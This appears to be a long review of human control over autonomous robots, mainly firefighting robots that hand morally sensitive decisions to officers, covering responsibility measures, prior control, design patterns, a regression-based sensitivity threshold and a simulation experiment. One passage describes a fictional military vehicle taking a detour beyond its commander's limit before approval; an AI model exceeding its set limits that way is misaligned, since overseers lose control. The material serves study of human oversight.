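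One way to resolve this is to ask whether the machine's output already contains a trade-off between values. A temperature reading does not, and neither does an estimate that the roof has a one-in-five chance of falling within ten minutes, though the estimate may be wrong. A recommendation to keep the crew out does, and so does a ranked list of options, even if the machine presents it as information. On this test, a handover is full if the machine reports only facts and probabilities, and partial if it recommends or ranks options.

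The test is imperfect because choosing which facts to report also involves values. A robot that reports the victim's age but not how many of the firefighters have young children draws attention to only one of these considerations. A brigade can reduce this problem by deciding beforehand what every report must include, so that people choose the facts.

### Measuring a person's share

A person who receives a recommendation may have little effect on what happens, even if they have the final say. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to calculate this effect. Their model measures causal responsibility, meaning how much a person contributes to outcomes, but not whether the person deserves blame.

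The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that has the symbol H. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that anyone can predict with certainty has an entropy of zero. The human share of responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action that the person and machine carry out together. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action without any knowledge of these Y values. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once they are all known, which Douer and Meyer attribute to the person. The ratio is 0 if the Y values completely determine the action and 1 if they have no bearing on it.

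When a machine makes a recommendation, Y, and a person always makes the final choice, X, the formula becomes

Resp(Z) = (H(X, Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

where H(X, Y) is the uncertainty about the recommendation and the choice taken together.

In a hypothetical set of 100 fires, a robot recommends sending the crew into 50 and keeping it out of the other 50. An officer makes the final choice and rejects only one recommendation of each kind.

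| | Officer sends the crew in | Officer keeps the crew out |
|---|---|---|
| Robot recommends going in | 49 | 1 |
| Robot recommends staying out | 1 | 49 |

The robot recommends each option half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The crew also goes in half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. The four proportions in the table (0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49) give an H(X, Y) of about 1.14 bits. The officer's share is therefore

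(1.14 − 1) / 1 = 0.14

She made all 100 final choices, but her share of causal responsibility is only 14 per cent. If she had rejected five recommendations of each kind, her share would have been about 47 per cent.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imaginary weapon that sorts objects into targets and harmless look-alikes, with an operator who has separate information and the final say. If the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, the operator's share fell below 20 per cent. If it was more than three times as good, the share was close to zero. Requiring the operator to approve each attack produced the same share as letting the operator veto it, because the operator had the same information in both cases. These results are calculated rather than observed in real operators. They assume a perfectly rational person who knows how good the machine is,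 and they ignore time pressure.

The operator's share was larger when the operator and the designers disagreed about how bad each kind of mistake would be. When the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator, a large disagreement raised the share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, because the operator had reason to rely less on the machine. This matters for moral decisions because people often differ over values. An officer who cares much more about her crew than the robot's designers did may keep considerable influence even if the robot judges the fire better.

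The formula can produce odd scores. An officer who did the opposite of every recommendation would score zero, because the recommendations would predict her choices perfectly. If the robot recommended going in every time and she agreed in 98 cases out of 100, she would score 1, because a recommendation that never changes cannot explain the variation in her choices. A more serious problem is that an officer who studies every case and independently agrees with a good robot gets the same 14 per cent as one who approves without looking. The full formula also counts measurements taken by the machine as part of the machine's contribution. An officer could therefore be handed the whole decision and still score zero, if she saw the fire only through the robot's sensors and always responded to the same readings in the same way.

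The model therefore only partly supports the premise about sharing. A recommendation can reduce a person's influence over the outcome without necessarily reducing their knowledge, ability or authority. Good advice may add to what an officer knows, and she keeps the formal authority to reject it. A more defensible premise is that sharing makes it hard to tell whose judgement decided the matter, and that a reliable machine gives a sensible person reason to defer.

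But if deferring is sensible, withholding the recommendation may lead to worse decisions. Defenders of full handover need to explain why the robot's greater accuracy should not settle the matter. One explanation, from Miller, is that machines cannot recognise moral properties such as innocence, and can only follow physical stand-ins for them, such as a rule to shoot only at two-legged figures who carry weapons and wear a certain colour. A robot might predict better than any officer whether the roof will hold without understanding why a firefighter's life matters. That supports giving the officer its prediction but not its recommendation, though it does not prove that she will decide better that way, which experiments would need to test.

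### The person who takes the blame

Giving one person the whole of the hardest decision might simply provide someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and shields the technology from it.

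Van Diggelen and colleagues apply the term to a driver who must suddenly take over from an automated car in difficult traffic. Devitt describes soldiers in a similar position. The military habitually sorts wrongdoers into "bad apples", who know what they should do and choose otherwise, and "mad apples", who can no longer tell what they should do. Devitt adds "cooked apples", who are sane and well-meaning but have lost their autonomy, awareness and ability to act because the system gives them such a small part in the decision.

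The objection is decisive against late handovers. If a robot transfers the decision ten seconds before a roof collapses, the officer becomes answerable for a decision they lack the means to make. Miller describes a military case where an operator can physically override a weapon aimed at a single attacker near civilians, but has no time to make an informed judgement. Miller holds commanders jointly responsible for the outcome if they still choose to deploy the weapon. A fire brigade should likewise hold the people who designed or approved a late handover responsible for it.

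An early handover gives the officer time to decide, but she may still depend on the robot for information. If it reports that a blocked stairwell is clear, she should answer for how she weighed the report, and the people who built or tested the sensors should answer for the error. To judge these separately afterwards, investigators need a record of what she saw and when. Without that record, everyone else could avoid blame by saying that the whole decision was hers.

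Earlier is not always better, because the earlier a person decides, the less they know about the circumstances in which the decision will take effect. An officer who hears of a possible victim before the robot has entered the room has plenty of time to decide but very little information. The right moment is when the robot has enough information to describe the choice and the officer still has time to make it. In some fires there may be no such moment.

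Handing over the decision also places a psychological burden on the person who receives it. Douer and Meyer warn that people may blame themselves for outcomes to which they contributed very little. With full handover, the person's contribution is real, but an officer who chose to leave a victim behind may find that harder to live with than having followed a rule. Brigades already expect incident commanders to bear this burden. They would be expecting the same of robot operators, and would have to choose, train and support them for it.

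### Deciding before the mission

If time is so valuable, people could make the moral decisions before the robot sets out. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control. Under real-time control, by contrast, a person decides when the moral problem arises or shortly before. One of their examples is a surveillance drone that may come across civilians and would invade their privacy by flying low. Under real-time control, a person notices the civilians and decides whether the drone should climb. Under prior control, the person forbids low flight over civilians before take-off, and the drone follows that rule. A pre-emptive handover is a form of real-time control, although the threshold that triggers it is a form of prior control.

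Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that prior control can be enough. He calls some conceptions of meaningful human control "bans in disguise" because they require human control over every individual attack, which excludes any weapon that selects its targets after launch. This requirement would rule out anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades. He adds that a weapon that scatters several warheads might fail this requirement with each one. Article 36 accepted that one attack can include several targets, so this last point is a weaker objection to its version of the requirement.

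Wood argues that control comes from limits people set before launch. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from farm machinery or bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. They can also limit its range, its explosive power and the time before it switches itself off. His argument assumes that the users act in good faith and that the weapon does not keep learning after launch.

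The charge of a disguised ban applies to the definition under which machines make no moral decisions. If every decision that affects safety or privacy is moral, a robot could hardly choose a corridor by itself. The charge applies less well to full handover above a threshold, which doesn't affect most of the robot's work. But in a large disaster, with dozens of victims and one officer, even a high threshold could halt the robots.

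Another of Wood's examples shows a limit of prior control. A "smart" thermostat, which its owner can adjust only in the morning, senses that the owner is wearing a thick sweater and cools the office. A colleague whose medical condition makes cold dangerous then arrives for a meeting. Wood says that the thermostat remained under the owner's control and that the owner merely forgot about the colleague. This answers who is responsible, but the colleague may still fall ill, and an owner who remembers at noon can no longer adjust the thermostat.

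Devitt develops prior control into a formal document, the advance control directive. The model is the advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would work with lawyers, engineers and operational experts to rehearse missions in simulation, slowing down those that are too fast to follow and speeding up those that are too slow to hold anyone's attention. The directive would then set out:

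- what the machine can do, and in which conditions;
- the missions and actions that the commander authorises;
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
- which people answer for which functions;
- the records that the machine must keep for later review.

Devitt suggests that setting rules for robots that search tunnels for trapped miners is one of the less controversial uses. The planning must also cover inaction, for example by settling whether an unmanned vessel should reveal its position to help people on a stranded boat.

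Medical experience gives reason for caution. Devitt cites extensive evidence that advance care directives often have no connection with the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations go deep enough to anticipate what will happen. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that it will keep to the agreement. The restriction helps, but a robot that keeps to an outdated instruction has the same problem as the many medical directives that fail because circumstances change.

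*Meaningful Human Command* is also the title of a paper by Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), who propose a looser arrangement. They want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", based on the military practice of mission command, in which a commander states a mission's purpose and limits and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it. Devitt's directive spells out authorised actions, whereas Hepworth and colleagues would let the machine choose how to act within the commander's intent. They also place accountability at the level of the military unit.

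Their fictional example is an unmanned vehicle that must take an unconscious soldier to surgery during a battle. The commander chooses a partly hidden route over a faster, more exposed one, and tells the vehicle to report any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the way, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message fails to get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it partway through.

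Hepworth and colleagues present this as a good use of initiative, and the vehicle may well have made the best choice. But it traded the soldier's time against the risk of discovery, which is a moral decision on the strict definition, and it did so outside the limit it had been given. If the soldier had died on the detour, the commander could have explained the original order but not the decision to exceed it. Because approval came after the vehicle had set off, it added accountability but not much control. The example also shows why full handover needs a default for times when the machine cannot reach anyone.

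Accountability therefore does not always require a fresh human decision, because prior control can provide it. Prior control works best when people can foresee the relevant circumstances and keep the machine within them. Real-time control is better when the decision depends on facts that nobody could have known in advance, such as which stairs are still standing and how badly the victim is hurt. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and using real-time control for last-minute changes. Eight soldiers who tried a simulated mission with robots gave this approach some support. Several valued meaningful human control but did not want to approve many of the robot's actions. Because there were so few participants and the simulation was meant to explore an early design, their comments are only suggestions for designers.

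### Responsibility among several people

The argument begins from the need for someone to answer for the decision, which may be a group. Miller holds that people are jointly responsible when each does their part to achieve a shared end, believing that together they will achieve it. In his example, a soldier sees a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Members of a drone crew study close-up images and confirm it, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each person is responsible for their own action and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. The institution's rules might make the commander alone officially responsible, but the others would still be morally responsible.

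Full handover does not require a brigade to give the whole decision to one person. The whole decision has to pass from the machine to people, but if responsibility can be joint, an officer and a doctor can make it together when they have time to confer. Miller's account even supports excluding the machine, because he denies that robots can take part in joint action. A robot pursues the end its program gives it, and does not hold that end because the others hold it too.

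Miller's account poses a bigger problem for the argument when people start a machine and then make no further decision. He accepts that commanders may deploy a weapon that selects and attacks incoming aircraft when there are too many for an operator to judge one by one. The commanders would be jointly responsible for the results even though nobody had decided about any particular aircraft. This contradicts the premise that whoever answers for a decision should also make it. However, Miller allows this only in restricted conditions, and he thinks commanders should prefer a weapon that waits for a human decision if it would do the job. By the same reasoning, a fire that leaves an officer several minutes to decide would call for a human decision.

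Joint responsibility can also give everyone an excuse not to act. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself. With so many stages, each person can say that someone else was responsible. Miller proposes designing institutional roles that assign duties to particular people in advance, so that investigators can later check whether each person did what the role required. A brigade could make one officer responsible for the threshold, another for the operator's training, and the operator for the decision about the crew, but full handover settles only the operator's responsibility.

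### Control that varies with the setting

Amoroso and Tamburrini object to any uniform standard because, in their view, the amount of human control a weapon needs depends on the kind of weapon and where people use it. For example, the naval gun system Goalkeeper, which van Diggelen and colleagues describe, can fire autonomously at fast incoming missiles. Its users allow this only on open water, where the targets are easy to identify and falling debris is less harmful. Requiring a person to decide about each missile would protect very few people and could get the crew killed, but the same requirement would make much more sense for an armed robot in a city.

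Amoroso and Tamburrini still want people to perform three functions in every case: to act as a safeguard against unlawful attacks, to be in a position to bear criminal responsibility, and to ensure that moral agents take the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. They apply the strictest levels of control by default because nobody can be certain how autonomous weapons will behave. States may relax these levels only for exceptions they have listed in an international agreement.

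This is a good objection to the claim that every moral decision needs a full handover, and accepting it strengthens the argument. A threshold already makes control depend on the situation. The default rule adds a burden of proof: a brigade would hand over life-and-death decisions unless it had specific grounds for an exception. But this default is less cautious in rescue work than in war, because the victim may die while the robot waits for an officer.

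A brigade might therefore divide its decisions according to how much time there is to decide and how much depends on the particular case. The robot could put out a small fire in an empty room without asking anyone. If sensors showed the roof starting to fall, it could immediately sound the order to withdraw, under a rule the officers had agreed beforehand. If it found an injured victim and the building was likely to stand for another ten minutes, it would report its findings and leave the whole decision about the crew to an officer.

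## Design studies: how a system decides when to hand over

A brigade that wants its robot to leave the most serious decisions to an officer has to specify how the robot will recognise those decisions. Before writing that rule, the robot's designers need to decide which parts of the moral work to give to people and which to the robot.

### Patterns for dividing moral work

A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and machines share a job, including what the arrangement requires and where it is likely to fail. In *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2020), van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues applied such patterns to moral decisions. In their drawings, human and machine figures lift blocks that stand for kinds of work, and a series of frames shows the work passing between them. The drawings let people from different disciplines discuss a design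 without first learning one another's vocabulary.

Van der Waa and colleagues separate the moral decision from the work that surrounds it. One task is recognising that a situation is morally sensitive, which they call moral supervision. Another, which may also be needed, is explaining the moral context to whoever decides. A machine that does either task needs some model of human values, so people must first state those values and build them into the machine. Four patterns divide this work differently.

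| Pattern | Who recognises a sensitive situation | Who decides | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human moral decision-maker | The person, who also supervises the routine work | The person | With too much or too little to do, the person misses decisions |
| Supported | The person | The person, after the machine explains the moral context | The explanation may bias the person |
| Coactive | The machine | The person and the machine together | The person depends on the machine, and the handover may take too long |
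| Autonomous | The machine | The machine, using values that people gave it beforehand | People may be unable to state their values adequately |

In one of their examples of the supported pattern, a doctor interrupts a surgical robot to repair a complication. The robot points out that the repair would reduce the patient's quality of life, which conflicts with what the patient said before the operation. The doctor then considers this when deciding, instead of acting on instinct. Under the coactive pattern, the doctor could be busy elsewhere until the robot called, and the robot would then help make the decision, for instance by ruling out some options.

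Pre-emptive full handover, which is not one of the four patterns, combines the robot's moral supervision from the coactive pattern with the human decision from the supported one. The officer no longer has to spot every sensitive decision, and the robot leaves the choice to the officer. But the combination also has weaknesses from both patterns. The robot may fail to recognise a sensitive decision, and when it does recognise one, its explanation may sway the officer. Van der Waa and colleagues offered their patterns as illustrations and had not yet tested them.

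A later military version concentrates on when people exercise control and what they must know to do so. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, describe five patterns:

- One person controls the machine in real time and needs an accurate picture of the situation, including its ethical and legal aspects.
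- Several people control it in real time. The crew of a Reaper drone, for example, includes a pilot and a sensor operator, and often a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. Each may have only part of the picture if the group has all of it.
- People give exact instructions beforehand and need to foresee the circumstances the machine will meet.
- People give the machine a goal and let it choose the actions, so they must also understand how it turns goals into actions.
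- People and machines work as a team, which requires well-founded trust and which van Diggelen and colleagues considered not yet feasible.

They advise designers to have a compelling reason before moving down this list, because each step makes the system harder to build and test, and makes it harder to say who is responsible. Good reasons include an unreliable radio link, events too fast for a person to follow, and too many machines for the available operators. A brigade with ten robots and one officer would have too few operators, but it could still keep real-time control of a few decisions if the robots could identify them.

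### The firefighting design and its focus group

Verhagen and colleagues adapted a pattern of this kind for firefighting in 2024. Their paper describes handing over a sensitive decision as a change to "complete human control", made for "pre-emptive" reasons.

The paper gives several reasons for this design. Robots have no legal standing, so people must be accountable for what robots do. A wrong moral decision by a robot could lead to deaths and leave a responsibility gap. The paper also expresses doubt that a fully autonomous moral agent is feasible or desirable in a team with people. These reasons support having people make these decisions, but they do not show that a complete handover is better than one in which the robot also gives advice, and the paper does not compare the two.

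The expert discussion in Verhagen and colleagues' study is not evidence for complete and pre-emptive handover, because this was already part of the design the experts received. The five experts were an engineer, a lawyer, a human-factors specialist and two computer scientists, all of whom had published on meaningful human control. For about an hour and a half, they responded online to six deliberately provocative statements about how to measure such control.

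Most of the experts saw value in the cascade approach, which scores four things in order: how much operational control is exercised, how involved the operator is, how well the operator can understand and interact with the robot, and how well the operator understands their own moral responsibility. After the first step, each result is the lower of the new score and the previous result, so a weakness at one step limits everything after it. Verhagen and colleagues give the example of an overloaded operator whose results are 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced one whose results are 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator ends with the lower result but may be easier to help, because that operator might lack only the ability to interact with the robot, which fewer messages could restore. The inexperienced operator might need training in several skills. The experts therefore wanted to see every score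 as well as the final result.

They also rejected the idea of a pass mark because they saw meaningful human control as a matter of degree. One objected that "a threshold is a way of automating the decision". The remark was about scores for human control, but it applies equally to a robot that uses a threshold to decide which cases a person will see.

The experts did not accept good outcomes as proof of control, because an operator who is fully in control can still make a mistake and a robot that nobody controls may happen to do well. Outcomes over many missions could still serve as indirect evidence. Verhagen and colleagues therefore proposed several measures. Researchers would pause a simulated fire at random moments and ask the operator about the building and the robot. They would also count how often the operator stepped in when it mattered, check the team's decisions against firefighting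 guidelines, and interview the operator about responsibility and the reasons for any missed decisions.

The interview matters because an operator can miss a decision for different reasons. All five experts thought that a miss caused by overload indicated a lack of meaningful human control. One expert added that an operator who could not have known a decision was sensitive should not be held responsible for it, and that the question then is whether the designer should be. These are the views of one small group, analysed by one researcher, and they produced only a plan for measuring control.

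### A score for moral sensitivity

To make the design work, Verhagen and colleagues needed a robot that could estimate moral sensitivity. With the Rotterdam Fire Brigade, they looked at four decisions:

- whether to continue searching for victims or switch to containing the fire;
- whether to put out the fire or evacuate people first;
- whether to send firefighters in to find the source of the fire;
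- whether to send them in to rescue an injured victim.

Expert firefighters named the four features they considered most important for each decision. For a rescue, these were the time until the building might collapse, the temperature, the distance between the victim and the fire source, and how long the fire had been burning.

Verhagen and colleagues then wrote two versions of each situation with different values for these features, and 54 people rated how morally sensitive each one was, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extremely). Raters also described what would have to change for their rating to differ. Most of the resulting 1,153 data points probably came from these imagined changes, since 54 people rating eight situations gives only 432 ratings.

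The researchers fitted a linear regression model to the data for each decision. Such a model starts from a fixed number and adds or subtracts an amount for each feature. They dropped the duration of the fire because it did not significantly predict the ratings. The rescue model is

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

Here M is the predicted moral sensitivity and R is the number of minutes until the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is near the fire source and 0 if the victim is far from it.

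Suppose the building will stand for 30 minutes, the temperature is above the safety threshold and the victim is near the source. Then

M = 6.47 − (0.050 × 30) − 0 − 0.48 = 4.49

Verhagen and colleagues built two simulated robots that used the same models with different thresholds. One hands over a decision to a person when M is above 3.5, and the other only when M is above 5.0. In this fire, the first robot hands over the rescue decision and the second makes it alone. The table adds three other cases, all with a victim near the source.

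| Minutes to collapse | Temperature | M | Threshold of 3.5 | Threshold of 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Above safety threshold | 1.99 | Robot decides | Robot decides |
| 30 | Above safety threshold | 4.49 | Person decides | Robot decides |
| 15 | Above safety threshold | 5.24 | Person decides | Person decides |
| 30 | Below safety threshold | 2.58 | Robot decides | Robot decides |

The choice of threshold has large practical effects. With a high temperature and a victim near the source, the first robot starts handing over when just under 50 minutes remain, and the second when just under 20 remain. If the temperature is below the safety threshold, M can never exceed 4.56, so the second robot would never hand over a rescue decision, even if the building were about to fall.

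The other models also have peculiarities. In the decision about whether to keep searching, the score depends almost entirely on whether there are people inside. One known victim adds 4.63 to a starting value of 0.37, while an unknown fire source adds only 0.39. In the decision to look for the source, several known victims add 3.26, but an unclear number of people adds only 2.27. With 120 minutes to collapse and a temperature close to the safety threshold, the score is 4.44 if there are several known victims and 3.45 if the number of people inside is unclear. In the second case, even the more cautious robot would make the decision itself because it had less information, although a brigade might well want it to hand over the decision for that reason.

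### Why 4.2 was the reference point

Survey respondents also rated how comfortable they would feel if the robot made each decision, from −3 to +3. Verhagen and colleagues fitted a line relating comfort to moral sensitivity, and it crossed zero at 4.2. On average, people were comfortable with a robot deciding below that score and uncomfortable above it, so the researchers treated 4.2 as the appropriate threshold. They chose 3.5 and 5.0, which are roughly equally far from 4.2, to create one robot that involved people more and another that involved them less.

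The researchers acknowledge that the 4.2 threshold is still subjective, since there is no absolute standard for when a person should take over. Using people's reactions is better than picking a number at random, and a brigade that ignored those reactions might find that nobody accepted its robot. But an average may conceal people who became uncomfortable at much lower scores. Comfort also doesn't ensure accountability, since people could feel at ease with a robot making a decision that nobody could justify to a victim's family.

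For a brigade, 4.2 would be a reasonable starting point for discussion, but the officers who set the final number would still have to explain why they chose it.

### Who judges that a decision is sensitive

The main objection to this design is that recognising a sensitive situation already takes moral judgement. Van der Waa and colleagues support this view, since they say moral supervision includes identifying the moral dimensions of a situation and deciding whether they are significant enough to need special treatment. A robot that does this alone has made a moral decision before any officer hears of the case.

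In the rescue model, however, the robot has very little to judge. It estimates the time to collapse, the temperature and the victim's distance from the source, then does a short calculation. People chose the features, rated the situations and set the threshold. An officer with the same three readings could do the calculation on paper. The robot is therefore closer to the self-steering torpedo than to the naval vessel that has to interpret threats, even though it compares an estimate with a threshold.

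This reply assigns the judgement to people, but they made it before the fire and without knowing the details. The rescue model does not include the number of victims or their ages, so a room with one adult would get the same score as the same room with four children. These factors are missing because the survey described the rescue of a single injured victim and gave no age, not because anyone decided they were morally irrelevant.

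A more sophisticated classifier might detect the children. Verhagen and colleagues mention machine learning and language processing as other ways for a robot to infer human values. But an officer could not check such a classifier by hand, and it would have to interpret what people consider sensitive. The designer therefore has to choose between a simple rule and a complex one. People can understand the simple rule, but it overlooks much of the situation, while the complex rule may take in more but leaves more of the moral judgement to the machine.

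The objection is correct that full handover does not leave every moral judgement to a person at the scene, but it is much stronger against a complex classifier than against a simple rule. A brigade can defend a simple rule if the operator can overrule it and named people answer for its features and threshold. Those named people would also have to answer for the children the rule failed to consider.

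### Thresholds as prior control

Setting a threshold before a mission is a form of prior control, and it fails in the same way as other forms. Van Diggelen and colleagues imagine an operator who sends a drone to photograph a village and plans a route that avoids its sacred buildings. If the drone encounters a funeral procession, it has no instructions for what to do. The operator made a moral decision in advance but did not foresee the circumstances, and so may lose control. The four children would similarly surprise a brigade using the rescue model.

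One precaution is to limit how far ahead people have to predict. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that the Harpy, a weapon that circles in search of enemy radar, is limited to two hours of searching partly for this reason. A brigade could likewise review its thresholds when it arrives at a fire instead of relying on those it chose a year earlier.

Another approach is to treat unfamiliar circumstances as a reason for handover in themselves. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to deploy robots and other physical AI systems safely, recommends checking before and during each task whether conditions still match those the system has evidence for. If they do not, the system can restrict the task, refuse it, or refer it to a person. A firefighting robot could hand over any rescue with more than one victim because its model was never meant for that case. This would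 help only with differences that the robot's sensors could detect.

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, want teams to write down the conditions for changing a robot's autonomy before they set out. The plan would include any numerical thresholds and who has moral and legal responsibility for what. The level of autonomy would depend partly on how much people trust the robot. An unreliable drone flying near civilians would have to give up control, while a slow vehicle mapping an empty building could continue alone. In the firefighting design, this would mean lowering the handover threshold for a robot with a faulty heat sensor, even though the victim's situation was no more sensitive.

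Such planning takes time that emergency teams may not have, particularly if they are working with an unfamiliar robot. For this reason, Webb and Hunt suggest that emergency services adopt a standard approach. A standard would help officers know what to expect from a borrowed robot, although thresholds that suit an office fire might not suit one at a chemical plant.

### Missed decisions, needless handovers and the override

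If the robot wrongly keeps a sensitive decision, the operator is the only remaining safeguard. Verhagen and colleagues classify the operator's responses using signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people distinguish a signal from noise. They apply it only to decisions that the robot keeps.

| | Operator takes the decision | Operator leaves it to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is sensitive | Hit | Miss |
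| The decision is not sensitive | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of the robot's mistakes that the operator corrects, calculated as hits divided by hits plus misses. The true discovery rate is the share of the operator's interventions that were necessary, calculated as hits divided by hits plus false alarms. Two of the experts thought the hit rate far more important for meaningful human control, because an unnecessary intervention still leaves a person in charge.

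Suppose a mission involves 100 sensitive decisions. The robot recognises 90 and hands them over, and the operator catches four of the other ten, a hit rate of 40 per cent. People therefore make 94 of the 100 decisions. If the robot recognised only 60 and the operator caught half of the rest, the hit rate would rise to 50 per cent but people would make only 80 decisions, so a brigade that looked only at the hit rate would choose the worse arrangement.

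The scheme also omits needless handovers, where the robot passes on a decision that the operator did not need to make. With a lower threshold, the robot keeps fewer sensitive decisions but makes more needless handovers. A robot that handed over everything would keep no sensitive decisions, but the operator would have so many decisions to make that the important ones might get very little attention. Designers therefore need to count needless handovers as well, and to test a threshold with as many robots and victims as one operator may have to deal with.

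These counts depend on knowing which decisions really are sensitive. No instrument can establish that, so researchers have to use a reference cutoff, such as 4.2. Lowering it to 3.8 would turn some correct rejections into misses, even if the robot and the operator behaved exactly as before. Researchers should therefore report the cutoff with any hit rate they publish.

The operator can use the override only if they know which decisions the robot is keeping. Verhagen and colleagues' simulated robots announce every allocation, including those to themselves. This gives the operator a chance to object, but the operator must also read about routine decisions, which is part of the work the robot was supposed to take away.

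An operator can also use the override to return a decision to the robot. Verhagen and colleagues count this as an inappropriate intervention if the decision scores above 5.0 and the robot has the higher threshold. An operator who is dealing with another victim may have good reason to do it, but it is also a convenient way to avoid making a grave decision. A brigade could require the operator to pass such decisions to another officer instead, or to record a reason for letting the robot decide, so that the operator at least answers for the choice to delegate.

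### What the message must contain

An officer who is handed authority without information cannot use that authority. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the handover message should give the current state, the hazard, the task in progress, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left to respond.

In the burning office, the robot might report a living victim who cannot walk, a temperature above the safety threshold and a building that should stand for another 30 minutes. It would add that it has not seen the stairs, that it can fight the fire while the officer decides, and that a crew would need to enter within ten minutes to get out in time. The officer most needs the ten-minute deadline, which is much shorter than the time to collapse because the crew must reach the victim and return. Knowing that the robot has not seen the stairs matters almost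 as much, since the officer may otherwise assume they are clear.

Every message in the simulation described the situation and the options, identified who would decide and gave the predicted sensitivity. Verhagen and colleagues tried two additions. One showed how much each feature had contributed to the sensitivity score, which would help an operator judge whether the robot had classified the case correctly. The other listed possible good and bad consequences of each option, which bears more directly on what to do. The researchers wrote these consequences by hand before the study. That leaves people in charge of the moral content, but the list may omit the consequence that matters most in a particular fire.

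Neither addition recommends an option, so both are compatible with full handover. A sensitivity score does not favour sending the crew in or keeping it out. A list of consequences could favour keeping the crew out if it described the danger to the crew vividly and the danger to the victim in a few dry words. Designers would have to test the wording for such effects.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for a log of each transfer, showing who or what was in control, when this changed, what information supported the change and whether the recipient took over. Without a clear acceptance, the robot may wait for the officer while the officer assumes the robot is still handling the case. An acceptance button would settle who makes the decision, but it would not show that the officer had understood the message.

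### Planning ahead for more warning

The rescue model's score rises as the time to collapse falls, so it tends to give people the decisions they have least time to make. With a high temperature and a victim near the source, the more cautious robot makes the decision alone when 60 minutes remain but hands it over when 45 remain. The model predicts people's judgments of how morally sensitive a situation is, which depend partly on urgency, but a rule for early handover also needs to account for how long a person will take to decide.

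Forecasting could give the officer more warning. Suppose the robot has 80 minutes before collapse and is forecast to reach the last rooms when 40 minutes remain. If the temperature is still high then and the robot finds a victim near the source, the score will be 3.99, above the lower threshold, so the robot can warn the officer 40 minutes ahead that a rescue decision may be coming. The officer could use that time to check the crew's equipment and learn the layout, then make the decision if the robot finds someone.

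*Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a system of this kind for automated cars. A planning program simulates where the car's current decisions will lead, using a simplified model of the road and of what the car can do. A second program compares the predicted situations with descriptions of dangerous ones and rates how critical they are. If the car is approaching roadworks it may be unable to handle, it can ask the driver to take over well before an ordinary system would sound its alarm.

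They planned to test this in a driving simulator while drivers were busy with another task. Each driver would try four kinds of handover and then rank them: a beep at the last moment, the beep with an earlier request to take over, the beep with a later explanation, and the beep after both a request and an explanation. The paper offers a way to lengthen the warning but reports no results, so it doesn't show how much drivers would benefit. In a fire, early warnings would also be wrong more often, because the robot would be predicting conditions in rooms it had not yet seen. An officer who prepared for several rescues that proved unnecessary might pay less attention to the next warning.

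Wiehr and colleagues also use planning to look for alternatives that make a handover unnecessary, such as a manoeuvre that avoids the dangerous situation. The firefighting robot could similarly cool the building before anyone went in. With 30 minutes to collapse and a victim near the source, bringing the temperature below the safety threshold would reduce the score from 4.49 to 2.58, and even the more cautious robot would then make the rescue decision itself. The crew would be safer, but the victim would have to wait while the robot fought the fire. Whether to cool the building first is therefore also a morally sensitive decision, and the robot should hand it over before it starts cooling.

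## Experiments in simulated firefighting and triage

Even a well-chosen threshold may not leave an officer in control. The officer may be too busy to make the decisions the robot hands over, or may not notice which ones it makes itself. Researchers have looked for both problems in simulated fires and a simulated hospital.

### The firefighting experiment

Verhagen and colleagues tested their two robots in a simple computer game, and each of 72 participants worked with both. The game showed a building from above, with 14 offices, several fires and victims to rescue. Participants read the robot's messages and replied with buttons, and they could take any decision from the robot or give one back. The building would collapse after 150 simulated minutes of six seconds each, so a mission lasted at most 15 minutes.

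The robots followed the same firefighting rules and differed only in their thresholds for handing over a decision. The less autonomous robot handed 70.62 per cent of decisions to the participant, and the more autonomous one 18.58 per cent. Each participant saw the same kind of message with both robots: the basic one, the one with feature contributions or the one with possible consequences.

Most participants rescued every victim, and neither the choice of robot nor the kind of message detectably affected the number of rescues. Participants' attitudes, behaviour and scores for control did differ between the robots. The table gives mean ranks.

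| Measure | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | 76.16 | 63.75 |
| Agreement with allocations, as stated afterwards | 80.44 | 64.56 |
| Agreement with allocations, as shown by behaviour | 87.26 | 57.70 |
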